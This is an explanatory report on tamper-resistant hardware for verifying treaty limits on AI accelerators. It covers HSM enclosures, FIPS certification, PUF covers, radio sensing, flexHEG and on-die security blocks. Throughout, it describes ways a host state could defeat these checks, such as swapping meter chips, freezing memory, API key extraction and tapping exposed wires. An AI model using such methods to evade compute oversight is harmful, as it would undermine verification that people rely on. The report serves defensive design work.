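On an H100, a counterfeit chip of this kind would achieve little by itself, because the GPU still checks Nvidia's signature on each boot stage and holds the identity key in its own fuses. But if the separate chip also stored the usage count, the state could replace it with a new chip with a count of zero, or with a counterfeit that reported any number the state chose.

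The obvious defence is to pair the two chips at the factory. Each would hold a secret that the other could check, and the accelerator would not work with a different chip. Their messages would also need protection against replay, such as the rolling counters that, according to ServeTheHome, AMD uses in the memory encryption of its Versal Premium Gen 2.

Pairing shifts the attack to the smaller chip, which is likely to be made on an older process, where FIB and laser attacks have already succeeded. A laboratory could dismantle the original, read the pairing secret and load it into a replica that never counts. The accelerator would not detect the swap, and its silicon would be untouched. This is a strong argument for putting the meter on the accelerator's die, even though flash, the usual rewritable permanent memory, is hard to build there and the designers would have to use fuses instead.

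### Protecting the back of the die

On 12 November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, its first chips with built-in protection for the back. AMD bonds a second die, full of sensors, over the entire back of the main one. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the chip will not start if somebody tampers with the sensor die or removes it. The chips also have an additional glitch detector that can register disturbances on two supply lines at once. AMD plans to ship the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

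*AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology as the intended markets. These customers often build their own protective enclosures, and the sensor die is meant to spare them some of that work. The chips combine processors, programmable logic and modest AI units, but none is a data-centre accelerator.

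Heat would make the same protection difficult to put on an accelerator. An accelerator gives off hundreds of watts, nearly all through the back of the die, and a sensor die would sit in the way. AMD and others already stack working dies in high-power products, so the problem may be solvable. Nobody seems to have announced an accelerator with such a shield.

The protection would also work better against lasers and optical probes, which need a running chip, than against IOActive's method, which does not. A chip that refuses to start gives the attacker nothing to disturb or observe, but a key stored in fuses remains there, and AMD has not announced that the sensor die erases it. A host state willing to lose the accelerator could strip off the shield and read the memory underneath. To prevent this, the chip would have to derive its key from irregularities in the shield itself, using the shield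 as a physically unclonable function (PUF), as O'Gara and colleagues suggest for shipping enclosures.

Chipmakers are also covering the back of the die for reasons unrelated to security. In older designs, power and signals share the wiring on the front. Intel's 18A process moves the power wiring to the back, which leaves more room for signals and delivers current more efficiently, and TSMC's A16 process does the same. The metal on the back would block light, and cutting through it could deprive the transistors of power. Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin accelerators do not have this wiring, so any agreement that covers existing stocks would have to assume that the back of the die is exposed.

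Power wiring on the back of the die cannot detect an attack, so it only slows an attacker down. It also blocks the view of chipmakers' engineers, who look for faults from that side. They will have to develop other ways to see inside these chips, and a government laboratory could use the same methods.

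## Active tamper response in service: IBM's cryptographic coprocessors

AMD's sensor die will guard a single chip, but banks have guarded whole circuit boards for decades, because their own staff or a visiting repair engineer might try to steal the keys that protect customers' PINs. Banks keep those keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers in enclosures that erase the keys when somebody breaks in. IBM's 4758, a card for servers, was the leading commercial HSM in the early 2000s, and IBM has since developed a line of successors. If a usage meter and its attestation key sat inside such an enclosure, the host state would have to get through it without triggering the erasure.

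### From lid switches to a hidden mesh

In the first HSMs, the key memory's power ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. *Tamper Resistance* describes how manufacturers then added photocells and tilt switches because attackers could cut through the casing instead. A repair engineer could still disable these sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

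By about 2000, the better manufacturers had separated the batteries and other serviceable parts from the core of the device and potted the core, setting it in a solid block of epoxy. A dishonest engineer would then have to cut or drill into the epoxy, which the bank's guard was supposed to notice. But the guards did not understand the work, and someone patient with a knife could scrape the epoxy away and probe one of the chips. In the example, the host state has six days during transport with no guard present.

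In the mid-1980s, IBM's µABYSS system used loops of thin nichrome wire, wound loosely through the epoxy around the board, to detect tampering. If a tool broke the wire, a sensing circuit erased the keys. But an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away until the wires showed, then connect a bypass around each stretch of wire before cutting it.

The 4758's membrane is a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conducting patterns running through it. IBM surrounded the sheet with chemically similar potting, so an attacker cutting inwards has trouble seeing the conductor, let alone attaching anything to it. A solvent that removes the potting would probably attack the sheet too. Under the membrane is an aluminium shield that blocks radio emissions. IBM put it there so that nobody could cut a slot in it to serve as an antenna. A filter on the power supply keeps the chips' activity from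 showing in the current they draw.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on protected enclosures for AI hardware, describe monitoring a mesh by its resistance or its capacitance. A cut raises the resistance and a short circuit between neighbouring loops lowers it, so the circuit has to detect both changes. Petrie and Aarne put the reaction time of such sensing at around a millisecond.

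### Memory that remembers too long

An HSM keeps its keys in static RAM, which needs power to hold its contents, so the alarm circuit can erase them quickly. If the memory is cooled below about −20 °C, it can hold its contents for several seconds without power, and at liquid nitrogen temperature for minutes, which may be long enough to break through the mesh and move the memory chips to a test rig. Besides temperature sensors, some modules have radiation sensors, because ionising radiation can burn data into the memory.

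Data can also burn into memory with long use. One security module had kept the same master keys for some years, and at power-up about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values on their own. That is enough to recover a key, because if six bits of a 56-bit key are wrong, there are only about 32 million combinations to check, which a computer can do in seconds. An attestation key might stay in the same cells for a decade, so the designers of a treaty meter would have to move it around or regularly invert the stored bits.

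The effect also varies between batches. Anderson warns that a product might pass a test with one make of memory chip and fail it with the same make bought a year later, because the manufacturer has no reason to care about this property. A certificate for the original design would not reveal the change.

### What a level 4 certificate covers

The US government rates cryptographic modules under FIPS 140, a standard with four levels. Licensed laboratories test the modules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the programme. At level 2, a module must show evidence of tampering. At level 3, it must also resist opening and erase its keys if somebody opens a cover. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases every unencrypted key. The maker must also show that abnormal temperatures and voltages cannot expose the keys,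 which matters given the glitch attacks on bare processors.

IBM's engineers had originally proposed six levels. The standard adopted their first three and made the sixth its level 4, which left a large gap between levels 3 and 4. According to Anderson, experts could often break level 3 devices easily. Many of the better commercial products aimed between the two, at what the industry called level 3.5. For a treaty, a level 3 certificate would be poor evidence that a device could resist attack by a state laboratory.

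IBM designed the 4758 to stop "funded organisations", its term for teams of specialists with the best analysis tools. It was the first commercial product to earn level 4, but not every version did. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* lists a later model, the 4758-023, at level 3 for physical security, with additional protection against abnormal conditions. Another certificate that Cryptsoft reproduces, which covers the card's boot software and operating system, gives an earlier model level 4 for physical security but level 3 overall. Neither certificate names the banking application that most customers ran on the card.

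NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives the newer IBM 4770 level 4 overall, but "N/A" for the mitigation of other attacks, where a maker could claim protection against methods the standard did not test. The security policy on sec-certs, a site that collects such documents, limits the validation to fixed configurations and excludes firmware updates. An owner who installs an urgent security fix may therefore have a device that is no longer certified.

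FIPS 140-3, which came into force in 2019, replaced the American text with references to an international standard, ISO 19790. According to Encryption Consulting, the new standard added testing against non-invasive attacks, such as measuring power use, at the higher levels. ISO 19790 also requires level 4 modules to protect against deliberately induced faults. These changes answer part of the criticism, reported by Anderson, that the old standard ignored flaws in the software interface and some side channels. But a laboratory still tests only some samples against a published list of requirements, whereas a state could spend years on one product and need only one method that works.

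### Who holds the rating now

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with level 4 ratings, sold by IBM and a smaller American company, Private Machines. Most of those ratings have since lapsed. NIST had set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving certificates under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, to its historical list. The 4770 certificate carried that date, as did the 4769 certificate, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. The certificate for an older model, the 4767, had already moved there, as NIST's *Certificate #3164* shows.

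IBM has applied for certification again, and on 30 November 2026 two versions of the 4770 were on NIST's *Modules In Process List*, under review for FIPS 140-3. IBM therefore seems to hold no current level 4 certificate, although its enclosures are no weaker than they were in the summer.

Private Machines completed validation sooner. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes its ENFORCER R1 as a level 4 enclosure that erases its secrets as soon as somebody tampers with it, and NIST validated the successor, the ENFORCER R2, on 9 November 2026. NIST's public list doesn't show levels, but CyberSecTools' *Private Machines Inc*, an entry in a product directory, says the company engineered the R2 to meet level 4. The R2 may well be the only device with that rating under the new standard. Unlike an ordinary HSM, which protects only a few cryptographic functions, it can run standard operating systems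 and applications inside the enclosure.

The same list includes Nvidia's H100, which NIST validated on 28 July 2026. A bare GPU has no envelope that detects drilling, so its security level must be lower. A treaty that required only "FIPS-validated" accelerators would let the host state keep chips with no tamper response.

### The 4758 lost its keys through its commands

Petrie and Aarne note that no one has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, but add in a footnote that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. Their reference leads to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), which describes an attack that left the enclosure intact. The Cambridge researchers called the device extremely tamper-resistant and knew of no physical attack that would reach its keys.

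The attacks went through the software that banks used to operate the card, IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA). A program on the server sends the card commands, for example to check a PIN or to encrypt a key for another branch, and the card returns results without revealing the keys. CCA was supposed to require two or more people to combine their permissions for sensitive operations. Mike Bond found commands that were harmless one at a time but leaked key material when combined.

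Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, turned this into a working attack that needed only one person with limited permissions. They collected the data in a single ten-minute session at the card, then worked elsewhere, using a programmable logic board to try possible keys for DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys. The board cost $995, according to an announcement Elias Levy posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq.

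Such a search is practical if the attacker has samples from many keys and needs to recover only one of them. At 30 million guesses a second, finding one particular DES key takes about 38 years on average, while finding any one of 16,384 keys takes about 41 hours. (The speed and the number of keys are illustrative.) The attacker can then use the recovered key to obtain more valuable keys, because the card will encrypt them under it for export.

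Clayton and Bond extracted the key that a bank uses to calculate its customers' PINs, working in a simulated banking environment. Todd Arnold (2002) of IBM replied on the same mailing list that the company had fixed the flaw to the researchers' satisfaction, and that nobody had reported such an attack on a card in use. A software update was enough because the attack had not broken the hardware's protections.

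Other HSMs have failed in similar ways. Bond, Daniel Cvrček and Steven Murdoch reverse engineered the software of a Chrysalis-ITS module, the Luna CA3, and found that anyone could introduce a key that authorised the export of live keys. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune sent malformed input to an emulator of a Gemalto module until it failed. The flaw this exposed also worked on the real device, where it let them permanently install their own firmware and download every secret.

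A host state would control the server beside the meter and could send any command as often as it liked, so the meter should accept very few commands. It might need only one, which takes the inspectors' random number and returns a signed count. Anderson found that the 4758 inherited most of its flaws from older products with which it had to stay compatible, and that Visa kept requiring new operations that introduced new weaknesses. Inspectors would probably also want new features over the years, and each one would need the same scrutiny as the first version.

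### How much the physical record proves

Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005, and never found a way past its hardware. Their failure is better evidence of the hardware's security than a certificate, because they had broken many other chips and would have gained reputation by breaking this one. But an intelligence agency with more money and more cards to ruin than a university group might have succeeded in secret.

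In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov defeated a weaker design, the Vasco Digipass 270, which is battery-powered and has protective wires in epoxy, much like µABYSS. He etched it with acid, masking the parts he wanted to keep, and exposed the chip while it was still running. A live attack on a wire mesh is therefore possible with good laboratory technique. The 4758's membrane is a later design and harder to attack, but nobody has published a test of Skorobogatov's method on it.

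Simpler attacks have defeated payment terminals. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson examined two tamper-detecting models common in British shops. They tapped the line between the customer's card and the terminal, using a bent paper clip on one model and a needle on the other, without setting off an alarm. The sensors protected the terminal's own keys, but the card details and PIN travelled over a wire outside the protected area. A meter could fail in the same way if a level 4 enclosure protected its key but the signal it counted arrived over an exposed wire. The host state would then tap or cut the wire without touching the enclosure.

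Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. They do not describe how a state would do it, and the makers disclose little about their defences, so outsiders cannot easily confirm or refute this judgement. Secrecy helps banks, whose opponents are mostly thieves, but it is awkward for a treaty, because each side would have to trust an enclosure whose design it could not examine and which one side's companies might have built.

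Tamper response gives the defender an advantage whatever the odds of each attempt, because an attacker who fails cannot try again on the same device. When a voltage glitch on an AMD processor failed, the attacker lost about three seconds and tried again, but a slip of the drill in a 4758 erases the key. If a state had to open 10,000 enclosures and succeeded nine times out of ten, which would be remarkable, it would still have to explain 1,000 disabled devices.

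### Living with the alarm

The sensors need a battery to work while the device is in a crate or on a shelf. For example, a one-ampere-hour lithium cell supplying 20 microamperes would last 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. If the parties to an agreement replaced batteries every five years, 10,000 enclosures would need 2,000 replacements a year. Futurex, a competitor of IBM, makes an HSM whose battery customers can replace themselves. In an idle stockpile, the battery would be the only power source, and letting it run flat would disable the enclosure, as a break-in would.

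Temperature is the hardest condition to accommodate. Futurex allows storage between −20 °C and 65 °C, but aircraft holds can get colder than that. Military devices, by contrast, have to survive from −55 °C to 155 °C and still protect their secrets from an attacker who freezes them. Vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference can also set off an alarm. If the enclosure has a radiation sensor, the parties might have to check whether customs officers plan to X-ray the crate.

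A designer can set the sensors to ignore more of this, but the sensors will then miss more attacks. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a small rate of false alarms would cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips, where each alarm can interrupt a training run. In an idle stockpile, a false alarm interrupts no training but still destroys evidence.

If a bank's hardware security module (HSM) erases its keys by mistake, the bank can reload its master key from copies kept in separate safes, but an attestation key that a device generated itself has no copy. Inspectors would have to watch the device generate a new key, add that key to the registry, and decide what to believe about the period before the erasure. The device may also be beyond repair.

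The alarm also has to disable the accelerator. An HSM without keys is useless to a thief, but an accelerator with a disabled meter can still train models, so a host state might set off the alarm on purpose and then run the chip unmetered. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the alarm could delete a key the GPU needs to start. Each false alarm would then disable an honest owner's accelerator, a loss of about $20,000 for an A100.

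Suppose the host state ships 10,000 protected accelerators from site A to site B, and one in a thousand arrives with a dead enclosure and its keys gone. The inspectors could assume that those ten ran for the whole six days. That adds 1,440 hours of use, compared with 1.44 million if every chip had run, so a cheat could gain very little by hiding among the false alarms. Two hundred dead enclosures would add 28,800 hours, and the cause would be harder to settle. The state might blame a cold aircraft hold, but even a temperature recorder in the crate couldn't rule out cheating, since the state could have chilled the crate itself. It would be simpler to agree beforehand that a dead enclosure counts as a used chip, whatever the cause, and to make the shipper responsible for keeping the crate warm.

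## Enclosing an accelerator that gives off 1,200 watts: the flexHEG proposal

IBM's enclosure protects a card that does cryptography and little else. An enclosure for an AI accelerator would have to let out far more heat, and it would need something inside to keep track of what the accelerator does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, proposes such a design, known as flexHEG. A small separate chip, the guarantee processor, sits in the enclosure with the accelerator, observes its work and signs statements about it, for example that the accelerator stayed idle or offline.

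In the technical volume, Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The processor could then treat the accelerator as a black box, and the processor's designers would not need the manufacturer's secrets. An existing prototype is simpler and measures only an accelerator's power draw. That might be enough for the journey from site A to site B, because a chip in a crate should draw no power.

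David Dalrymple, who had the original idea, imagined an enclosure so secure that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that nobody could justify that much trust in a device before it had been widely used. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations.

### Chip, board, tray, rack or building

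The enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or an entire building. Petrie and Aarne find that small enclosures are generally harder to attack and large ones quicker to build. A chip-scale enclosure can be added early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam to alter the logic under it. But it has to fit each accelerator's design, which requires the manufacturer's help. An enclosure with standard tray or rack dimensions fits many products, but one hole in it exposes everything inside.

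Large enclosures also need repairs more often, and ideally nobody opens an enclosure after sealing it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. That makes at most about 360 hardware faults, or one per accelerator every six and a half years. The table applies this rate to Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 accelerators in trays of four, and to a building the size of Meta's cluster.

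| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Average time between hardware faults | Enclosures to defeat for 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 6.5 years | 10,000 |
| Board | 2 | 3.3 years | 5,000 |
| Tray | 4 | 1.6 years | 2,500 |
| Rack | 72 | 33 days | 139 |
| Building | 16,000 | 3.6 hours | 1 |

The times are pessimistic, since a restart probably fixed many of the faults. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators into the box so that it keeps working after a few fail. This works in the NVL72, where switches connect every accelerator to every other, but a single failure causes problems in the grids that Google builds from its own accelerators. Idle chips would fail much less often than those in a training cluster, so sealed racks look more practical for stockpiles that nobody is supposed to use than for working data centres. However, a host state that could defeat a rack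 enclosure would have to do so only 139 times.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI models, combines controlled entrances and shielded racks with accelerators that keep models safe under physical attack. The standard assumes that the owner wants to keep intruders out. Under a treaty, the owner may be the one tampering with the chips, and the guards work for the owner. The building also no longer protects a chip once it is moved to another site.

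Petrie and Aarne estimate that a best-effort tamper-evident enclosure, adapted from existing technology, could go into existing data centres within one to three years. They estimate that building protection into the accelerator itself would take longer, with one to four years for the change to reach all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones.

### Getting the heat out

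Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, nearly all of which would have to pass through a shell around the chip. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

temperature difference = power × thickness / (conductivity × area)

If the chip has 16 square centimetres of silicon and the layer is a plastic foil 0.3 millimetres thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across the foil would be 1,200 × 0.0003 / (0.2 × 0.0016), or about 1,100 °C. The chip would fail far below that temperature. A silicon layer 0.1 millimetres thick would add less than one degree, not counting the joints on either side of it. A thin sensor die like the one AMD has announced is therefore far more plausible at this boundary than a plastic membrane like IBM's.

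If the wall is further out, a fluid can carry the heat through it. Air that warms by 20 °C must flow through the box at about 50 litres per second to remove 1,200 watts, and a rack of 72 accelerators would need 3,600 litres per second. The wall needs large openings for this much air. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight line of sight to the inside, and using a radio sensor to check that nobody has disturbed the foam.

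Water that warms by 10 °C removes the same 1,200 watts at about 0.03 litres a second, a flow that fits through a thin tube. The tube could cross the wall through a similar protective layer. Alternatively, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the box and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. This design leaves no opening for a tool, but it probably requires sealing a pump in with the accelerators, and the whole box would be out of service if the pump failed.

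The host state would also control the coolant outside the enclosure, and could use it to chill the enclosure and keep the memory readable after a power cut. The enclosure would need temperature sensors close to the keys, set so that a winter start-up in an unheated hall does not trigger them.

### A cover that produces the key

A device with a PUF cover, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest for shipping, calculates its key from the cover, whereas IBM's battery-backed mesh guards a key stored in memory. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) studied covers with two layers of 16 thin copper tracks each. Each crossing of two tracks forms a tiny capacitor, and small manufacturing variations give every cover its own set of capacitances. A circuit under the cover measures 128 differences between the capacitors and derives a key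 from them.

The key disappears when the power goes off. At the next start, the circuit measures the cover again, recalculates the key, and uses it to decrypt the device's other secrets, which could include an attestation key. If somebody has cut the cover, the measurements change, so the circuit calculates the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. The cover needs no battery because no sensor has to run while the device is off.

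However, the values also change with temperature. Garb and colleagues put them on a scale from −10,000 to 10,000 points, which a designer might divide into steps of 500. At the factory, the device records how far each value lies from the middle of its step and corrects later readings by that amount. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 129 points, so about 95% of readings stay within their step, and an error-correcting code repairs the others. But heating a cover from 20 to 60 °C moved some values by up to 1,500 points, or three steps.

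A code that repairs all the effects of heat might also repair the damage from a drill, which would give the attacker the key. Drilling a 0.3-millimetre hole cuts at least two tracks, which causes large errors in a few groups of values. Garb and colleagues designed a code that uses this difference between drilling and heat. In simulations based on measurements of real covers, the key had 100 bits of security, so an attacker with a drilled cover would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses.

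Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* that a cover needs at least 459 measured values for 128-bit security, a common standard, and that 1,400 would be enough. The cover that Garb and colleagues studied has 128 measured values. Maringer and Hiller also proved that earlier schemes either miss their security target or leak part of the key through the stored correction data. A cover the size of a server tray would have room for more capacitors, but reading them takes time.

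Petrie and Aarne warn that a PUF might take seconds to produce its key, whereas a mesh alarm reacts in about a millisecond. Garb and colleagues needed 50 milliseconds to read 128 values. At that rate, 1,400 values would take about half a second, although a circuit that reads several at once would be faster. Such a delay is fine at start-up, but perhaps too long to stop someone who breaks in while the device is running and the key is in memory. Designers therefore add a faster alarm that works while the device is on. It can run on the device's own power supply and needs only enough stored charge to finish erasing the keys if the attacker cuts the power.

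While the device is running, the key also travels along wires and sits in registers, where needles or a laser probe could read it. A PUF that can produce many different keys does not solve this, because the device needs the same key each time it decrypts the same secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest designing the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the cover.

Garb and colleagues give reasons to think this would work against needles. A laser can cut holes a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, which the cover can't reliably detect, but deep holes come out wider. Commercial probing needles have shafts too thick for the narrow holes, and a thicker casing makes the circuit harder to reach. An optical probe has no shaft, so it might be harder to keep out.

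### Radio waves inside the box

A cover has to fit closely around what it protects, which is awkward for a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) instead puts two antennas inside a metal computer case, one to transmit and one to receive. The received signal depends on how the radio waves bounce off everything in the case. The system records this signal when the case is sealed and raises an alarm if a later measurement differs too much.

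In tests, a robot pushed metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. In a working server, with its fans turning and its temperature changing, the system reliably detected a one-millimetre needle over ten days at a depth of 40 millimetres, almost halfway through the 90-millimetre-high server. The radio waves also cover some parts of a case poorly, so the designer has to add antennas there or accept blind spots.

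Staat and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not predict how an intrusion would change the signal. Some of the same researchers later questioned this in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025). They point out that an attacker could build a copy of the protected machine, study how a needle affects it, and then transmit a signal that hides the change. A host state with thousands of identical servers would already have copies to study.

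The proposed remedy is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which can switch between two states. The system changes the pattern, so an attacker who does not know the current one cannot prepare the right signal. The panel can also be tuned to make the system more sensitive. This matters because the original design used seven gigahertz of radio spectrum, more than regulators may allow. With that much spectrum, the system detected a 0.3-millimetre needle at all 250 positions tested, but with only 20 megahertz it missed 77% of them. Trying 50 random reflector patterns at one frequency reduced the misses to between 36 and 70%, still far too many for verifying a treaty.

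Radio sensing makes repairs easier than a mesh does, because a technician can open the case, close it, and record a new reference signal. Under a treaty, the system should accept a new reference only with the inspectors' signature. Otherwise, the host state could open the case, change the meter, and record a new reference so that the system accepts the altered case as normal.

### What the alarm should do

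The mildest response is to erase the keys, including one that the accelerator needs to start, such as the key that decrypts its firmware. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a state for long, because a single employee of the manufacturer could leak the decrypted firmware, and the state could then load it into all its accelerators.

The flexHEG proposal also describes three ways to destroy the accelerator. Large capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, which requires no change to the main die and so could suit existing products. Thousands or millions of antifuses spread through the chip could blow at once, but the manufacturer would have to design them in. If one controller read all the antifuses, a voltage dip like Kate's might make them appear intact, so each should sit in the circuit it disables. The third and most experimental option is a layer of nanothermite, a material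 that burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, proposed commercial detonators, which the speaker argued are cheaper and better proven than nanothermite. In eight tests of different arrangements, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The detonator itself may be reliable, but these results show that whether it destroys the chip depends heavily on the arrangement. The tests required official permits and licensed staff, and a working product would also need approval for transport.

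These responses suit different agreements. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough that no one could tamper with many devices unnoticed. They want the accelerator disabled only where an agreement has to bind a state that may openly break it. An agreement to keep chips idle is mostly a matter of verification, because if a state expelled the inspectors and switched its chips on, the other parties would know, even though the inspectors could not stop it.

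The host state would also find a destructive response hard to accept. The ten false alarms among 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example would require ten supervised re-registrations if the response only erased keys, but would cost the parties about $200,000 if it destroyed the chips. With rack-sized enclosures, a single false alarm could destroy 72 accelerators.

Cost may be a smaller objection than the risk to the host state, which would be installing a device, perhaps designed by its rival, that could destroy its accelerators. Petrie and colleagues propose separating the alarm from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design could hide a weakness or a timer in it. A hidden timer could wipe out a country's computing capacity if the device destroys chips, but would cause a diplomatic dispute if the device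 only erases keys. For an idle stockpile, erasing the attestation key and counting the chip as used seems better than destroying the chip.

### Six days in a crate

An accelerator in transit gives off no heat, but its enclosure still needs power to detect and respond to tampering. A radio sensor needs a battery, and Staat and colleagues treat even a brief loss of power as a breach. Capacitors charged during normal operation would gradually drain, so a tamper response that depends on them might not work by the third day. Nanothermite needs only a small electrical pulse, which a small battery could supply.

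The PUF cover suits the journey best. When the crate reaches site B, the inspectors connect the accelerator and send their random number. The device measures its cover, recovers its attestation key and signs the reading of 9,314 hours. If the host state ran the chip on the way without touching the enclosure, the reading includes those hours. If it cut the cover while the device was off, the device cannot recover the key or sign the reading.

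The host state's best chance would be to switch the device on and steal the attestation key while it was in use, before the alarm could erase it. The state could then sign a false report on a laptop and would no longer need an intact cover. A remote check would not reveal this, but an inspector who looked at the enclosure might find the hole.

The cover also handles cold fairly well. Nobody needs to read it in the aircraft, so the inspectors can let the crate warm up first, and Garb and colleagues measured covers from −20 to 60 °C. They did not examine vibration or drops, so it is less certain that a cover would still produce its key after six days in a lorry. In their scheme, a wrong key also sets off the alarm and erases the other secrets, so a cover bent by a hard landing would look the same as a drilled one.

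Garb and colleagues chose a scheme that lets the owner enrol the cover again after transport, with a new key. Re-enrolling would deal with slow changes in the material, but the inspectors must be involved. Otherwise the host state could cut the cover, fit another and enrol that one. The registry would help detect the swap, because the new attestation key would not match the one recorded at site A.

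Radio sensing would cope worse with rough handling. Staat and colleagues list a moved cable among the changes the system should detect, and a jolt on the road could move one. The designers could fix every cable in place with resin, but then nobody could repair the server, and allowing repairs was one of the main reasons to use radio.

### What it would cost a state, and when it could exist

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but that leaves open the cost per accelerator, which depends on how many accelerators each enclosure holds. Suppose defeating one enclosure without leaving a trace cost $50,000. To use 10,000 accelerators secretly, a state would have to spend $500 million if each chip had its own enclosure, but only about $7 million if each enclosure held a whole rack. Neither sum would necessarily deter a state that thought the accelerators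 were decisive. Petrie and Aarne rely on several barriers at once, such as a chip-scale shell inside a larger box, and on random inspections and intelligence work to catch an operation that could involve hundreds of people.

The enclosure also has to be cheap enough that companies will buy it. The flexHEG proposal's rough guess is that AI companies would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. On a $20,000 accelerator, even 20% leaves only $4,000 for the enclosure, its sensors and the guarantee processor.

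In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a team could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and there seems to be no public prototype of a complete enclosure for a data-centre accelerator. The estimate may still have been reasonable, since it depended on somebody paying for the work.

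Petrie and Aarne estimated that a full programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, mostly for the guarantee processor and its software. They expected adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to take only two to ten person-years. They wanted flexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027 because they expected developers to keep using accelerators installed in the 2020s well into the 2030s. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, both private donors, supported the detonator tests.

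IFP, an American think tank, published a proposal for a larger effort that would use about $30 million over three years, from public or private sources, to build a prototype and demonstrate it under realistic conditions. Chip companies would then develop it into a product. If the programme began in January 2027, the prototype would be ready at the end of 2029.

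## Two designs that expect some chips to be broken

Even if a state can defeat the best enclosures, designers can still make an attack take far more work or bring little benefit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that scatters thousands of small locks across the die, so that an attacker would have to repeat the work thousands of times on every chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a design that puts guards and separate checking machines around the chips, so that breaking a chip gains the attacker little.

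### Thousands of locks on one die

Petrie's design is an off-switch that stops a chip from working without permission but keeps no record of past use. Each lock, which Petrie calls a security block, controls a small but necessary piece of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. If many blocks don't work, the chip's results are wrong.

A block stores a usage allowance, which is zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to an authority, which under a treaty would probably be the inspectors. The authority signs the number, and the signature serves as the licence. The block checks the signature, adds a fixed amount to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it performs. It stops when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence cannot be reused, because the block generates a new number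 each time.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of the block and needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a block has just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a few broken chips do not matter. Petrie's main opponent is a secret non-state project with $1 billion to spend. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is $100,000 each, or five times the price of an A100. Petrie treats a state as a harder case because it may have helped to design or manufacture the chip and may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Unlike Petrie's state, which attacks openly, the host state in a treaty also has to hide what it did.

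Petrie's defence against voltage and laser glitches is that an attacker would have to upset many separate circuits. The blocks would also make their checks at random times, and a glitch detector in each block could reset that block's allowance. To resist FIB edits, Petrie would duplicate the counter inside each block and place the security transistors right beside the useful ones, so that a slip damages the chip. Some blocks could go in hard-to-reach places, such as the logic layer of the memory stacks. Key extraction does not threaten the main design, because the blocks hold only a public key, which is part of the circuit.

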